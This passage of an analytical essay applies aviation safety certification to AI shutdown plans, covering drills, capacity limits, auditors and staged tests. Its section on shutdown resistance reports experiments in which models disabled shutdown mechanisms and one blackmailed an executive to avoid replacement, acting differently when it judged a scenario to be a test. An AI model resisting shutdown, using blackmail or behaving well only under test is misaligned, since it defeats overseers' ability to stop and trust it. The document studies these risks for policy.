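Aviation also has an example of a safety case that failed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2002 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the documents left about 40 percent of the hazards "open". An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating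 years without a failed shutdown as evidence that its shutdown plan works, even if nobody had ever needed to shut anything down.

### Applying the aviation test

#### Earlier trials

The FAA accepts analysis most readily when a manufacturer can base its calculations on full-scale trials of similar aircraft. For AI, the only comparable case is the June shutdown, and there is no exact stopping time for it. By that standard, a developer could not yet certify a whole shutdown plan by analysis.

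The record could grow faster than it did in aviation. The servers, access controls and contracts with cloud companies may stay the same when a developer releases a new model, much as the doors and slides do when a manufacturer lengthens an airliner. Timings from an old model's shutdown could then support the plan for a new one. They would be less useful for predicting anything that depends on the model's behavior, such as how an agent responds when someone interrupts its task.

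#### Parts that can be tested alone

| Part of the shutdown | Separate test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the order to cloud companies | A timed, unannounced drill | Delays when several developers send orders at once |
| Blocking requests | Cutting off a group of test accounts | Faults that appear only when all accounts go at once |
| Ending agents' tasks | Stopping agents doing harmless work on an isolated copy | Programs that agents have started on other computers |
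| Switching to a backup model | Redirecting one customer's requests | Overload when every customer switches |

Developers can repeat some of these tests far more often than a manufacturer can evacuate an aircraft. By the calculation used for evacuation demonstrations, 299 successes in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that a mechanism works at least 99 percent of the time. Developers could run an automated test on an isolated copy that many times without injuring anyone. The result would apply to a real emergency only if conditions were like those in the test.

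The separate timings could go into a calculation similar to the one for aircraft exits. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to stop a model on its own servers and 55 on its research computers, while a cloud company needs 60, including 20 for its staff to respond. The predicted stopping time is the slowest of the three, 60 minutes, which is within a 90-minute limit. If the cloud company's staff take an hour to respond at night, its time rises to 100 minutes and the plan fails. A summed margin like the FAA's would still be 85 minutes (60 + 35 − 10), so a regulator should require each location to meet the limit with time to spare. A developer could get real figures from drills.

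#### Interactions between the parts

The most serious gap concerns continuity, because every customer's own test could succeed and the combined shutdown could still go wrong. Suppose a backup model normally uses 60 percent of its capacity, and the work of the model being shut down would take up another 50 percent. Any one customer can switch to the backup without trouble, but if all of them switch, demand reaches 110 percent of capacity and about one request in eleven fails. Only the developer has the figures needed to predict this, and it lacks them too if customers switch to a rival's model.

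The shutdown tools may be another weak point. If engineers use an AI model to operate their servers or diagnose faults, switching it off may slow the rest of the shutdown. Testing each tool while the model is running would not show this.

#### People who could be harmed

Volunteers in an evacuation demonstration accept the risk of injury. A live AI shutdown would mostly affect people who had not agreed to take part, including some who didn't know a service they used relied on the model. Anthropic described its suspended model as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The June shutdown also cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 to defend against hackers, and none regained access for two weeks.

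Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the harm from that shutdown. Without one, a regulator can't tell whether an hour-long test would be merely inconvenient or dangerous. The U.S. House bill would make the Department of Homeland Security consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems or earlier versions of a model, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a backup would work.

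#### Witnesses

FAA staff can stand beside an aircraft and see when the last person reaches the ground, but someone observing an AI shutdown would mostly see the developer's own records. An independent observer could partly check the developer's claim that the model had stopped by sending requests through each public service and noting when the last answer arrived. To check that agents working inside the company had also stopped, the observer would need access to the company's systems.

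California has begun to address who should do this work. Two laws passed in 2026 establish a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The November recommendations would let the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers could not choose their own.

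Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so outsiders might still see very little. Secrecy would make errors harder to find, as it does with evacuation data. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing the measured stopping time for each type of location without revealing how the mechanism works.

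### Models that resist shutdown or recognize a test

Passengers in a demonstration want to leave the aircraft, whereas some AI models in experiments have interfered with attempts to stop them. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave 13 models a simple task and warned them that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued. In one set of trials, a model did so 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Results varied greatly between models and with small changes in wording.

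In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions in an early version of the experiment conflicted, because the models had to complete a task and also accept a shutdown that would prevent them from completing it. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared in all three models tested. This makes a drive for self-preservation a less likely explanation. The result is still a concern for certification because people may also give unclear instructions in an emergency, so it is safer to put the shutdown mechanism out of the model's reach.

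Another experiment suggests that a model's behavior may depend on whether it appears to recognize a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it, and it had information it could use to blackmail the executive. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those in which it said the situation was a test.

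Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was contrived and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. They knew of no such behavior in real use. The researchers also didn't randomly assign which runs the model would treat as real, so something else may explain part of the difference. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

If the difference is real, though, it undermines live tests as well as analysis. Suppose a model interferes with 6.5 percent of shutdowns that it recognizes as tests and 55 percent of others. It would have about an even chance of getting through ten recognized tests without interfering, yet it would interfere with more than half of real shutdowns. Evacuation volunteers also know they are in a test and are calmer than passengers in a fire, but both groups try to get out. A developer should therefore treat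 good behavior in shutdown tests as weak evidence and rely mainly on controls that work whatever the model does.

### Live tests, analysis and staged tests

A live test is the best way to find problems nobody thought to include in a calculation. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off one group of users, and the company found it had to cut off all of them. An exercise that began with a similar order might have exposed that limitation without a crisis. Live tests also give staff practice and let companies that depend on the AI check whether their backups work.

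Analysis is better for emergencies that nobody should stage. A developer can't responsibly release agents onto other companies' computers to test how quickly it can stop them. RAND warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem, so a shutdown that is fast when timed from the order could still come too late. An analysis can vary the delay before detection to find the point at which the plan fails, but this requires reliable figures for how fast the problem would spread, which are scarce.

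Staged partial tests could supply many of the missing measurements at lower risk, a compromise similar to the MD-11's platform test. A developer could start by testing on an isolated copy of the system, then run unannounced communication drills with its cloud companies. Next, it could shut off one model in one region for a few minutes, after warning customers and confirming that critical services had a backup. If that went well, it could extend the test to every region.

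Before each stage, the developer should write down how long it expects the shutdown to take and how many requests it expects to fail. If the measured results keep falling within these predictions, the regulator has grounds to accept a calculation instead of a live test for the next model on the same infrastructure. Short regional tests also let the developer discover wrong predictions before an emergency.

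Stages of this kind would leave the problem of escaped agents largely to analysis and to experiments in isolated environments. An approval should therefore name the systems, locations and types of shutdown that the evidence covers. It should also lapse if the developer starts selling the model through another cloud company or gives its agents access to new tools, just as a new door or a moved attendant's seat reopens the question of whether an aircraft complies.
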